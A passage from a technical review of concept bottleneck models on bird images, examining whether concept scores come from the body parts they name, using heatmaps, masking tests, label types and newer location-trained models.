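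These figures come without a chance level, but we can estimate one. In a square box, a circle with that radius covers 14 per cent of the area, or about half that if the part is at the edge. The 18 per cent for body concepts is therefore hardly better than pointing at random, and the 4 per cent for legs may be worse. In a stricter test, the location had to be closer to the right part than to another part with the same attribute, such as a second black part. It was closer 56.9 per cent of the time with image-level labels and 51.9 per cent with class-level labels, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

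The fault here must lie with the concepts, because it can't lie with the map. Changing the labels makes a large difference even with the same architecture, and the post-hoc CBM's vectors came from class-level labels. This makes it more plausible that its vectors also depend on the wrong parts of the image. But the result doesn't directly apply to the post-hoc CBM, because its network has a much larger receptive field and its vectors were fitted after training.

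Small patches also lower accuracy. With class-level labels, concept accuracy was 95.8 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 90.4, 84.0 and 76.2 per cent for patches of 33, 17 and 9 pixels. Some concepts need a wider view, such as a wing's shape or a pattern that extends over the back. But a ResNet may also use the wider view to recognise the species and infer its labels, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from concepts that don't fit in a small patch.

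### Changing the picture

Blurring a part of the bird and measuring the change in the concept score requires no map. If the score for "black throat" comes from the throat, blurring the throat should lower it more than blurring an equal area elsewhere. Saralajew and colleagues ran this test on the BagNet model and on a concept embedding model, a type of CBM that represents each concept by a vector and a score. Both models had class-level labels.

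In the BagNet model, whose scores range from −1 to 1, blurring the body part that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by 0.437 on average. Blurring random areas lowered it by about 0.08, and blurring unrelated body parts lowered it by about 0.28. The scores therefore depend more on the matching part than on unrelated parts, but the unrelated parts still have a considerable effect. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, whereas blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

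In the concept embedding model, whose scores range from 0 to 1, blurring the part a concept names lowered that concept's score by 0.034, and blurring an unrelated part lowered it by 0.031. Blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases, so the prediction responded to the blurring even though the concept's score hardly did. Heatmaps could not have shown whether the score depended on the right part, because the network's receptive field covers most of the image.

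The same test could show whether the map or the concept is wrong in the post-hoc CBM. Suppose the map for "blue crown" peaks near the leg. The map is wrong if only blurring the crown lowers the score, but the concept is wrong if blurring the leg lowers it. Part of any drop may come from the blur itself, because a blurred bird is an unusual picture, so the comparison with equally large blurred areas elsewhere is essential.

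*Probing the Probes* reports a related experiment that keeps an object and replaces everything around it with a random image that doesn't contain the concept. For ordinary vectors with one weight per channel, accuracy fell from 84.8 to 57.1 per cent, where guessing would give 50. For vectors trained on the objects' outlines, it fell less, from 72.8 to 60.7 per cent. Pasting an object into a strange scene creates artificial edges, which may account for some of the loss in both cases. But the ordinary vectors lost more than twice as much accuracy, so a large part of it must have come from the background.

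## Why concepts are read from the wrong place

A score for belly colour can depend on the bird's head because the head often predicts the belly-colour label better than the belly does. This can happen whenever two attributes occur together. Class-level labels make it possible for every concept because they depend only on the species.

Let $V_{jk}$ be the label of concept $j$ for species $k$, and suppose that the features identify the species. For each species there is then a vector $w_k$ whose product with the feature vector $f(x)$ is 1 for photographs of that species and 0 for all others. Add up these vectors for the species that have the concept:

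$$c_j = \sum_k V_{jk}\, w_k, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad c_j \cdot f(x) = V_{j,k(x)},$$

where $k(x)$ is the species in photograph $x$. This concept vector gives the right label for every photograph, whichever part of the bird the vectors $w_k$ rely on. If they rely on the head, the head predicts all 112 concepts.

### Three species and two concepts

Take three species that differ in head colour, with these class-level labels:

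| Species | Head | White belly | Striped wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1 | 0 |
| B | yellow | 1 | 1 |
| C | blue | 0 | 1 |

The network has one channel for each head colour and a fourth that is active when a white belly is in view. A leaf hides the belly in one photograph in five. A "white belly" vector with weights 1, 1 and 0 on the three head channels and 0 on the belly channel labels every photograph correctly. The belly channel alone is right for 80 per cent of the photographs of A and B and all of those of C, or 87 per cent overall. Head weights of 0, 1 and 1 also label every photograph correctly for "striped wing", although the network has no wing channel.

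Training pushes the belly weight to 0, the only value that allows an exact fit to species A. The red-head and belly weights must sum to 1 when the belly is visible, and the red-head weight alone must equal 1 when the belly is hidden. If image-level labels mark a hidden belly as "not white", the red-head weight must instead be 0 and the belly weight 1.

If the belly were visible in every photograph, the two kinds of label would be identical, and the head and the belly would predict them equally well. With a penalty on the squared weights, two-thirds of the score for A would then come from the belly and one-third from the head. If seven more parts identified the species as well as the head does, the belly's share would fall to one-fifth. Image-level labels therefore don't help when the attribute never varies within a species.

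The correlation need not be perfect. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, consider a model that already knows some concepts and has to guess another. It has $s$ clues, each a value of a known concept. Each clue holds for at least a share $\beta$ of the images, and when it holds, it gives the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The model goes through the clues in order and answers at the first one that holds. Its error is then at most

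$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The first term covers wrong clues, and the second covers images with no clue. With ten clues, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08.

However, the proof multiplies the probabilities that each clue is missing, which is valid only if the clues are independent. If the ten clues always occurred together, 70 per cent of the images would have none of them. If half of those images had a white belly, the error could reach about 36 per cent. Birds' attributes are far from independent, so the bound doesn't apply to CUB as it stands. With class-level labels, the bound isn't needed, because known concepts that identify the species also determine all the other concepts.

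### Heatmaps of trained bottleneck models

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made heatmaps for individual concepts in CBMs trained on CUB. Their main method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image such as random noise, changes it step by step into the photograph, and adds up each pixel's effect on the concept's score along the way. The "wing pattern" heatmap covered the whole bird, and the "leg colour" heatmaps missed the leg with this method and two others.

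The same happened in a CBM with independent training, where the concept predictor learns only from concept labels, so pressure to predict the species can't be the whole explanation. But the evidence is a few pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing heatmap methods are poorly suited to concepts. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) adds that concepts with similar scores often have similar heatmaps. In one photograph of a sparrow, for example, brown upperparts, a striped breast and a bill shorter than the head had similar scores and similar heatmaps.

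Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned such observations into a number. They crop each photograph to the bird, compute a heatmap for the concept, and draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around its highest point. The trustworthiness score is

$$S = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{\#I_c}\sum_{x \in I_c}\mathbf{1}\left[\,r^{\text{true}}_c(x) \subseteq r_c(x)\,\right],$$

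where $C$ is the number of concepts, $I_c$ the set of images that have concept $c$, $r_c(x)$ the box and $r^{\text{true}}_c(x)$ the annotated location of the part. Unlike the concept location metric, it gives every concept equal weight, whether or not the concept ranks high in an explanation, and it leaves out images in which the concept is absent.

The table gives the scores in per cent for three kinds of CBM on three convolutional networks and one transformer, Swin-S.

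| Model | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 22.6 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 11.7 |
| Label-free CBM | 29.5 | 28.1 | 31.6 | 12.0 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 34.1 | 40.1 | 46.4 | 12.7 |

Huang and colleagues give no chance level, but the box covers 16 per cent of a 224 by 224 pixel image, the usual size for these networks. A standard CBM on a convolutional network is therefore only slightly better than a random box, and all three models on Swin-S are worse. Either these models' concepts depend on the wrong parts, or positions in a transformer's last layer no longer correspond to positions in the photograph.

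The post-hoc CBM does best on the convolutional networks, and much better than its near-chance results on the location metric would suggest. Cropping may explain part of the difference, because it puts the body parts in more predictable positions. Huang and colleagues also used a different heatmap method, Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM), because it gave these models the best results.

In one example, the heatmap for the concept "grey forehead" peaked on the bird's underside, and removing the head from the picture lowered the concept's probability only from 86.4 to 82.7 per cent. Both results indicate that the forehead mattered little.

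### Three measures based on changed images

Raman and colleagues rely on altered images throughout. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels needed to predict it, and say a model respects locality if pixels outside that region don't affect the concept's score. Let $g_j(x)$ be the predicted probability of concept $j$, $L_j(x)$ its local region and $k$ the number of concepts. They define three measures.

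Locality leakage is the largest change that anyone can cause without touching the local region:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x' = x \text{ on } L_j(x)} \left|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\right|.$$

Locality intervention replaces the image with another from the dataset that has the same label for the concept:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x':\ c_j(x') = c_j(x)} \left|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\right|.$$

Locality masking covers a region with a constant colour. The relevant version covers the concept's own region, and the irrelevant version covers the region of a concept elsewhere in the image. With $M_i(x)$ for the image after masking the region of concept $i$, and $S_j$ for the concepts whose regions don't overlap with that of concept $j$, the two values are

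$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|g_j(M_j(x)) - g_j(x)\right| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\#S_j}\sum_{i \in S_j}\left|g_j(M_i(x)) - g_j(x)\right|.$$

A model that respects locality should have a high relevant value and a low irrelevant one.

The intervention measure is the weakest of the three as a test of location, because it tests whether predictions are consistent, and a predictor can be consistent while using the wrong part of the bird. In the three-species example, the "white belly" vector that uses only the head outputs exactly 1 or 0 according to the label. Two photographs with the same label always get the same score, so the measure is 0, its best value.

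Leakage is a worst-case measure. Raman and colleagues measured it on synthetic images with one to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shapes are independent, so the shape at one position doesn't help predict the shape at another. Networks of three to seven layers all learned the concepts perfectly, yet their leakage was at least 0.4, and above 0.9 with seven layers. Depth affected leakage even when the number of weights or the size of the receptive field stayed the same. Weight penalties and training on adversarial images didn't bring leakage below about 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

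Correlated concepts can't explain these results, because the dataset has none. They show that specially constructed pixels elsewhere can override a shape, which is a known weakness of neural networks in general. The network need not rely on those pixels for ordinary images. For the seven-layer CBM, leakage was 1.0, but masking the concept's own region changed its score by 0.50 and masking another region changed it by only 0.05, close to what one would want. (The masking figures for these images need some caution, since the caption of the results table describes that test as omitted.)

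Masking gives much worse results on photographs. For CUB, the mask covers pixels no farther from the part's centre than 30 per cent of the image's width, except those closer to another part. COCO contains everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Model | CUB, relevant mask | CUB, irrelevant mask | COCO, relevant mask | COCO, irrelevant mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
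| Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, covering the part a concept names changes the model's prediction of that concept almost no more than covering another part. The small size of the average change is weaker evidence, because the average includes absent concepts. If a model already gives "white throat" a probability of 0.01, covering a black throat can hardly lower it. Raman and colleagues therefore also examined confident predictions about the tail's colour and shape separately, and found that even large masks over the tail changed them little. The pattern was the same when they filled the mask with average colours instead of black.

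They recommend concept embedding models and probabilistic CBMs, which had lower leakage on the synthetic images. The CUB results don't support that advice, because the scores there barely changed under any mask, including a mask over the part the concept describes. Their advice to train on more varied combinations of concepts fits the cause better. If some red-headed birds have white bellies and others have dark ones, a network can no longer predict the belly's color from the head.

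### Backgrounds

An object's surroundings can serve as a clue, just as another body part can. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other scenes, using more than 50 concepts and seven networks. Their concept vectors classify each cell of a network's grid as part of the object or not. These vectors learn from outlines of the object, so they have more guidance about location than the vectors of a post-hoc CBM. The researchers measured the overlap between the outline and the cells marked as part of the object, and compared it with the average for arbitrary backgrounds.

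Some backgrounds had a large effect. Against machinery, the overlap fell by 38 per cent for boats, 27 per cent for aeroplanes and 15 per cent for red foxes. The paper's figures give little support for the emphasis in its abstract and conclusion on the danger of missing animals on roads. Road scenes changed the overlap by less than 3 per cent for foxes, elephants, boars, horses, cows and sheep. For street signs, the overlap fell by almost 10 per cent on roads, where one would expect it to be high.

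A fall in overlap doesn't by itself show that a vector uses the background as evidence. A cluttered scene may contain more patches that look like the object, and a garden may contain real plants, in which case detecting them would count as an error for "potted plant". Schwalbe and colleagues filtered out scenes in which a classifier recognised the concept, but they acknowledge that some scenes containing it remain.

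Their comparison of training sets separates two possible sources of bias, the example images and the network's features. Vectors retrained on random backgrounds did better on random backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original ones, and even one new background per training image was enough. At least part of the bias therefore came from the original examples, which an analyst can change without retraining the network. Any weakness that remains may lie in the network's features.

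### The effect of the labels

For birds, the strongest evidence on the cause comes from the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, who trained the same network on both kinds of label. They examined a standard CBM and a concept embedding model, both built on a ResNet-18, and a series of models that differed in the size of the visible patch.

Concept accuracy suggests that a model can score higher on class-level labels by guessing from the species. A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would be only about 82 per cent accurate by these labels, but the standard CBM reached 94.8 per cent. Some of the difference may arise because the majority vote removed annotators' mistakes. The rest must come from predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not the image shows it.

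The AUCs for concepts support the same conclusion. With class-level labels, the AUC was 89 per cent for the standard CBM and 83 per cent for BagNet-33, which sees only patches of 33 by 33 pixels. With image-level labels, the standard CBM scored 64 per cent and BagNet-33 scored 70 per cent. The standard CBM, which has a wider view, did better only when recognising the species was enough to get the concept right. The two models also differ in other ways, such as how the photographs are cropped, so the width of the view may not be the only reason for these results.

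To measure how much information the concept scores carry about the species, Saralajew and colleagues froze the scores and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from them alone. With class-level labels, the classifier was right 72 per cent of the time when the scores came from a ResNet-50, 43 per cent when they came from patches of 33 pixels, 32 per cent for 17 pixels and 16 per cent for 9 pixels. Most of the information about the species therefore depended on a wide view of the image, although changing the network may also have made its features worse overall.

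Training on the species as well as the concepts also pushes the concept scores to carry information beyond their concepts. For the 33-pixel model, it raised the species accuracy of the frozen scores from 43 to 55 per cent and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent. Margeloiu and colleagues had seen a similar effect on knee X-rays. When they allowed a jointly trained CBM only one concept, it predicted the severity grade with a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for a model given the concept's true value, so the single score must have carried more than its concept.

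A small patch doesn't ensure that the model reads a concept from the right part. The table gives the audit's full keypoint test results for BagNet-33, as percentages of locations close enough to the annotated part.

| Part | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |
| All concepts | 42 | 48 |

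The chance level for this test may be about 7 per cent, half of what the distance in the audit's main text implies, because the appendix divides distances by 224, the side length of the cropped image in pixels. This makes the permitted distance only about 34 pixels. At that chance level, body and wing concepts beat chance under class-level labels, but tail and leg concepts fall below it, as they would if the highest scores clustered around the head.

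Image-level labels raise the overall figure by only 6 points because a 21-point drop for the head partly offsets the gains elsewhere. The model is right 4.4 times as often for the head as for the body with class-level labels, but only 1.3 times as often with image-level labels. Head concepts did well under class-level labels partly because the model read nearly every concept from the head, whether or not it belonged there.

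Comparing with a competing part avoids giving credit for this. If "black throat" and "black tail" both peak at the same spot on the head, the throat passes and the tail fails, so the average is 0.5. The measured average was 0.519 with class-level labels and 0.569 with image-level labels.

In a simple model, some scores peak on their own part and always pass, while the rest share a common spot and pass half the time. Under this model, a result of 0.519 means that about 4 per cent of scores peak on their own part, and 0.569 means about 14 per cent. Image-level labels reduce the problem, but most of it remains.

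The blurring test supports the explanation that the head stands in for the species. Blurring the head changed the predicted species in 49.4 per cent of cases, and blurring other parts did so in 13.9 per cent. The results also count against Huang and colleagues' explanation that averaging the feature maps mixes evidence from different places. BagNet-33 takes the highest score from a single patch instead of averaging, yet with class-level labels it still reads belly colour from the head.

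### What a changed picture can show that a heatmap can't

A gradient-based heatmap marks pixels where a small change would alter the score. Like a map from a late layer, it doesn't establish what would happen if the belly were covered. Masking the belly tests this directly, so it is better evidence that the score depends on that part, though a small effect is harder to interpret.

One difficulty is redundancy. Suppose a concept's score is the higher of two values, one from the head and one from the belly, and both are 1. Covering either part alone leaves the score at 1, but covering both lowers it to 0. Tests that cover one part at a time would show no dependence on either. If the score stays high when everything except the belly is covered, the belly is enough by itself.

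Another difficulty is that most CBMs turn each raw score into a probability using a function that flattens near 0 and 1, where even a large change in the score barely changes the probability. A raw score of 4.6 becomes a probability of 0.99, and half that score still gives 0.91, so removing half the evidence lowers the probability by only 8 percentage points. Comparing the raw scores avoids this problem. Comparing relevant and irrelevant masks for the same concept also helps, and on CUB that comparison shows hardly any difference.

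### When context is good evidence

People also use context to infer what they can't see. Someone who sees a cow in tall grass will correctly say that it has hooves. Similarly, a model that recognises a red-headed species may correctly infer a white belly behind a leaf. Class-level labels even require this inference, since they mark the hidden belly as white. Raman and colleagues note that a model has to use other parts, such as the chest, to predict the colour of a hidden tail, but they still argue that doing so undermines the explanation.

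Whether reading a concept from the wrong place makes an explanation false depends on what the explanation claims. "This animal has hooves" can be a sound inference from the rest of the cow, but "this is a cow because it has hooves" is false if the model inferred the hooves from having recognised a cow, because the hooves then added no evidence. Likewise, a bird's belly adds no evidence if its score comes entirely from the head. If the wing and tail scores also come from the head, an explanation that lists the belly, wing and tail as three reasons will lead a reader to think that three observations support the answer when only one does.

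The inference also fails for unusual individuals, which are often the ones a user wants to check. In the three-species example, a bird of species A with a dark belly still scores 1 for "white belly" because its head is red. The explanation is then wrong about both the bird and the evidence.

Correcting the "white belly" score may not help. Species A has the labels (1, 0) for white belly and striped wing. The correction changes the scores to (0, 0), which match none of the three species and are as close to C's labels as to A's. The final classifier learned from scores in which "white belly" meant "red or yellow head", so the correction affects its output as if the head color had changed, although the user never questioned the head.

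## Whether training a model to locate concepts solves the problem

A bottleneck model can read belly colour from the head because nothing in its training discourages it. Four recent models try to remedy this by training the location along with the concept. The spatially aware label-free CBM in *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) and LCBM, from *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, take the locations from CLIP and need no human concept labels. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is trained with human concept labels but no given locations. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) adds points that mark the parts of the bird.

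The table gives class accuracy on CUB in per cent, with the comparisons that each paper reports.

| Model | Human labels besides the species | Accuracy | Post-hoc CBM | Label-free CBM | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatially aware label-free CBM | none | 74.4 | 59.6 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| LCBM | none | 75.2 | – | 73.2 | 78.3 |
| SL-CBM | concepts | 60.9 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Part-factorized CBM | concepts, part positions | 88.9 | – | – | – |

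The underlying networks differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable. None of the models did worse than the post-hoc or label-free CBM beside it, and the first two scored 2 to 3 points lower than a network with no bottleneck. SL-CBM, which uses a ResNet-18, may lose far more, since Aysel and colleagues measured 75.4 per cent for a ResNet-18 without a bottleneck. The part-factorized model's 88.9 per cent owes much to a stronger pre-trained network.

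### Locations from CLIP

A red circle drawn on a photograph makes CLIP's image vector describe mainly what is inside the circle. Benou and Riklin Raviv use this to get a location for every concept:

1. They make 49 copies of each training photograph, each with a circle at a different position on a 7 by 7 grid.
2. They compare each copy with each concept name, which gives a 7 by 7 map of similarities per concept.
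3. They train a linear layer to turn the network's feature maps into concept maps that match these similarities.
4. They pool each concept map into one score and train a sparse linear classifier on the scores.

CLIP still receives the whole photograph, including the circle, so the target map for "white throat" can have high values at the throat because CLIP recognises the species.

The location test doesn't settle whether this happens, because it uses ImageNet images, concepts of the form "an image of a goose", and outlines of the whole object. The model labelled 76.9 per cent of pixels correctly as object or background, against 71.3 per cent for Grad-CAM. That is a good result for finding a goose, but it doesn't show whether the maps can distinguish the goose's bill from its neck. There is no location comparison with a post-hoc or label-free CBM.

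Users can also edit a concept map in one region. In one example, the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter, and raising the values of "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" around the lights corrected the answer. If the pooling is a plain average, though, the same edit in an equally large patch of sky would have had the same effect.

LCBM also applies CLIP to local regions, but it crops them out, so CLIP's input excludes the rest of the bird. On CUB the crops are 56 pixels wide and overlap. Each concept has a prototype, a learned vector meant to resemble the network's features wherever that concept appears. For each grid cell, LCBM uses CLIP to select the seven most similar concepts, and an auxiliary classifier learns to predict the species from a blend of their prototypes, with each prototype weighted by its similarity to the cell's features. This gives a map of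 where each prototype fits. A further penalty trains the whole network to bring the map of each cell's influence on a concept's score closer to the map for that concept's prototype.

The location tests on 300 CUB photographs define the active region as the part of a Grad-CAM map above half its maximum. LCBM's region contained the annotated part's point in 72.4 per cent of cases, against 65.3 per cent for the label-free CBM and 53.8 per cent for VLG-CBM. Part of that lead probably comes from LCBM's larger regions. They covered 51.2 per cent of the box around the part, against 37.6 per cent for the label-free CBM, but IoU was nearly equal, at 29.7 and 28.3 per cent. If these averages described one typical case, LCBM's region would be about 1.2 times the size of the box and the label-free CBM's about 0.7 times. The gain on photographs of cars is harder to attribute to region size, because IoU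 rose from 18.2 to 30.4 per cent.

The influence map that LCBM trains is the Grad-CAM map, apart from the removal of negative values, so the test measures what the training optimised. Blanking the part in the photograph is a more independent check. On CUB this left 79.3 per cent of LCBM's concept score and 87.2 per cent of the label-free CBM's. The drop is larger for LCBM, but most of the score survives without the part. (A function that flattens high scores may hide some of the effect, and there is no control with an equally large box elsewhere.)

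### Concept labels without outlines

SL-CBM computes one map per concept by applying a linear layer at every grid position. It also computes one similarity per concept by projecting a summary vector of the whole image onto that concept's vector. A cross-attention module, which weights one set of values by its match with another, combines the maps and similarities into concept scores. A linear classifier predicts the class from these scores. Training penalises wrong classes, wrong concepts and maps that are too spread out.

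The score therefore depends on more than the map. If the summary vector is enough to identify the bird as a redstart, "black throat" can score high whatever the map shows.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well SL-CBM locates concepts on RIVAL-10, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes with outlines for 18 attributes. The overlap (IoU) between SL-CBM's concept maps and the outlines was 16.2 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent for a post-hoc CBM on the same type of transformer and 6.2 per cent for one on a ResNet-50. CSS, a rival model built on CLIP, scored slightly higher, at 17.1 per cent. For whole classes, SL-CBM's maps overlapped with the object by only 0.14 per cent. Even a poor map of a large object should overlap more than that, so something may be wrong with how the test turns maps into regions.

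On CUB they masked each photograph with the model's own map and measured how the class probability changed, instead of comparing the maps with the part points. This tests whether the highlighted pixels are enough to recognise the species. A model whose map highlighted the head for every concept would pass.

### A fixed part for each concept

Ramachandram's model restricts which features each concept can use. It starts from DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, whose weights stay fixed. DINOv3 cuts the photograph into a 32 by 32 grid of patches and computes a vector for each. The part-factorized model then works as follows:

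1. A small network estimates the probability $g_n$ that patch $n$ is on the bird.
2. Each of 12 body parts has a learned query, which gives every patch a score.
3. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The weighted average of the patches, after a learned linear step, is the part's token.
4. Each of 293 attributes has a linear classifier that reads only the token of its own part. The other 19, which describe size and overall shape, read a separate token for the whole bird.
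5. A linear classifier predicts the species from the 312 attribute probabilities.

The score of patch $n$ for part $p$ is

$$S_{pn} = \frac{Q_p \cdot K_n}{\sqrt{d}} + \log(g_n + \varepsilon) - \frac{\lVert \Phi_n - \mu_p \rVert^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

The first term measures how well the patch's features $K_n$ match the query $Q_p$, where $d$ is the length of these vectors. The second multiplies the patch's weight by $g_n$, so background patches get little weight (the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero). The third lowers the weight of patches whose positions $\Phi_n$ are far from the part's expected position $\mu_p$. Training starts with $\sigma_p = 5$ patches, so a patch 5 patches away keeps 61 per cent of its weight and one 10 patches away keeps 14 per cent.

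Without that last term, nothing would assign one query to the beak and another to the tail, since swapping queries leaves the loss unchanged, and the queries would tend to all attend to the middle of the bird. An alignment loss then pulls each part's centre of attention towards the annotated point. Ramachandram varied the share of training images whose points this loss could use. A part counts as a hit if the patch with the most attention is within one patch of the annotated point.

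| Images with part points | Share of training set | Hits (%) | Class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.0 | 86.4 |
| 27 | 0.5% | 52.8 | 88.5 |
| 54 | 1% | 60.1 | 88.7 |
| 269 | 5% | 65.6 | 88.8 |
| 539 | 10% | 67.0 | 88.8 |
| 1,348 | 25% | 68.6 | 88.8 |
| 2,697 | 50% | 69.6 | 88.8 |
| 5,394 | 100% | 70.4 | 88.9 |

A random patch would score a hit less than 1 per cent of the time, so 8.0 per cent is above chance, though not by much for a point known to lie on the bird. The first 27 photographs account for almost three-quarters of the total gain. They can show at most 27 of the 200 species, so DINOv3's features must already distinguish beaks from tails in a way that carries over between species, and the points mostly serve to match names to those parts.

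Annotation alone doesn't guarantee a high hit rate. An earlier version of the model, trained with all the points and with boxes around the birds but without the position term, had only 36.4 per cent hits, even though its centre of attention was on average 1.1 patches from the annotated point. This can happen because the loss trains the centre of attention, while the test uses its peak. If attention is split between a bird's head and tail, the centre is on the body but the peak is on the head or tail.

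With all the points, hits rose from 8.0 to 70.4 per cent, while the mean AUC for concepts rose only from 73.3 to 75.7 per cent. Moving attention onto the right part made little difference to how well the model detected attributes.

Locating concepts well didn't prevent leakage either. Ramachandram compared the standard, jointly trained version with one trained sequentially. In the sequential version, accuracy fell from 89.0 to 77.1 per cent and the information that concepts carried about the species roughly halved, but concept AUC rose from 75.7 to 77.9 per cent. Randomly corrupting half of the concepts hardly affected the standard version but nearly destroyed the sequential version's accuracy.

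### The blue bunting

In one published example, the model correctly identifies a lazuli bunting on a cluttered branch, and its attention stays on the bird's blue plumage. The six attributes it predicts most confidently, each with a probability of 1.00, all describe blue parts, including the forehead, back, throat, nape and crown, but all six are wrong according to CUB's labels.

These predictions would pass a location test but fail an existence test. Ramachandram attributes the failure to the label or the colour vocabulary, since CUB records these parts under another colour. This is plausible because CUB's annotators often disagreed over similar colours. If so, the existence metric would penalise the model for describing the bird correctly.

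The probabilities of 1.00 are inconclusive because the standard version's concept probabilities are off by 22 percentage points on average. Training the model to identify species may have pushed "blue" to its maximum because that helps identify buntings. The sequential version's average error is 2 points, so its prediction for the same photograph would be better evidence. Several people could also relabel the colours without seeing the model's answer.

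A similar case shows how hard it is to tell from a picture whether the model or the label is wrong. For a Baltimore oriole, the model predicted a black crown with its attention on black plumage, but the label disagreed. Ramachandram attributes the error to the model's colour classifier, although the crown is described as black. For a Tennessee warbler, the model made three wrong predictions, about the back, nape and beak, each with a probability of at least 0.97 and with attention in the right region. The classifier is more likely to have caused these errors, because the bird is a uniform olive.

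### Whether a trained map is still evidence

A map that peaks on the throat is some evidence that the score comes from the throat if the model was not trained to locate concepts. Training that pulls the map towards the throat makes this peak expected, so it is no longer much evidence. The map still shows which patch vectors enter the score. The part-factorized model guarantees this, because its wing-colour classifier has no access to the beak's token.

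But the guarantee concerns tokens, and each of DINOv3's layers has already mixed information from all the other patches into every patch's vector. Suppose 20 per cent of the vector at the throat reflects the throat and 80 per cent reflects the rest of the bird. If someone painted the throat of an all-black bird white, the throat's blackness score would fall only from 1 to 0.8, even though the attention map would cover exactly the throat in both pictures.

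In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured this mixing. They divided birds into parts and trained linear classifiers to predict attributes from the features of each part. Their measure, part specificity, is the average precision with the right part minus the average precision with the other parts. They computed it with late masking, which runs the whole photograph through the network and then averages the features inside the part, and with early masking, which blocks all exchange between parts from the first layer on.

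For DINOv3 on CUB, part specificity was 0.019 with late masking and 0.070 with early masking. With late masking, a wing's features predicted head attributes almost as well as the head's own features did. Early masking leaves only the real correlations between parts, which are strong in birds. On photographs of faces, where attributes such as hats and smiles are less related, part specificity was 0.036 with late masking and 0.266 with early masking.

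The part-factorized model uses late masking with a DINOv3 network of the same size, which would explain why its concept AUC hardly depended on where the attention was. Aniraj and colleagues list bottleneck models with part-based concepts among those affected, but didn't test Ramachandram's model.

### Interventions that would tell

To test whether a concept prediction depends on the part it names, a tester can mask that part in the photograph before DINOv3 processes it, and mask an equal area elsewhere as a control. The attention weights should stay fixed at their values for the original photograph. Otherwise, when a black throat is covered, the throat query may move to another dark patch. Ramachandram computed the DINOv3 features once and stored them, so the reported evaluation never altered any pixels. The interventions in that evaluation correct the concepts of one part, which tests the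 final classifier's weights.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, ran tests of this kind on transformers that explain their answers by parts, though without named concepts. Let $e_n(x)$ be the evidence that a model credits to part $n$ of image $x$, and $x_{-n}$ the image with that part covered. The retained evidence is

$$\frac{\sum_n |e_n(x_{-n})|}{\sum_n |e_n(x)|}.$$

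In five existing models, 62 to 108 per cent of the evidence remained after the part's own pixels were removed. One of the five is PDiscoFormer, which Ramachandram calls the closest relative of the part-factorized model.

A score with a high constant level would also stay high when the part is covered, so these figures alone might exaggerate the leakage. The comparison with Tomczyk and colleagues' own model rules that out as the main explanation. When a uniform colour covered the part, the model retained 86.0 per cent of its score with ordinary attention, but only 5.9 per cent when it processed each part in isolation.

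They also had the trained models process each region in isolation. PDiscoFormer's accuracy on CUB fell from 88.8 to 55.9 per cent. Retraining brought it back to 85.1 per cent, so much of the loss came from the unfamiliar input. Another model, ProtoViT, originally scored 82.5 per cent but recovered only to 15.4 per cent after retraining.

Replacing a part with the same part from a photograph of another class, as Tomczyk and colleagues did, avoids the unnatural grey patch. In their isolated model, the evidence from the replaced part then pointed to the new part's class in 57 to 80 per cent of cases on the fine-grained datasets, and to the original class in at most 0.5 per cent. To test a concept model in the same way, one could paste a white throat onto a redstart. The "white throat" score should rise, and the scores for the belly and wings should not change.

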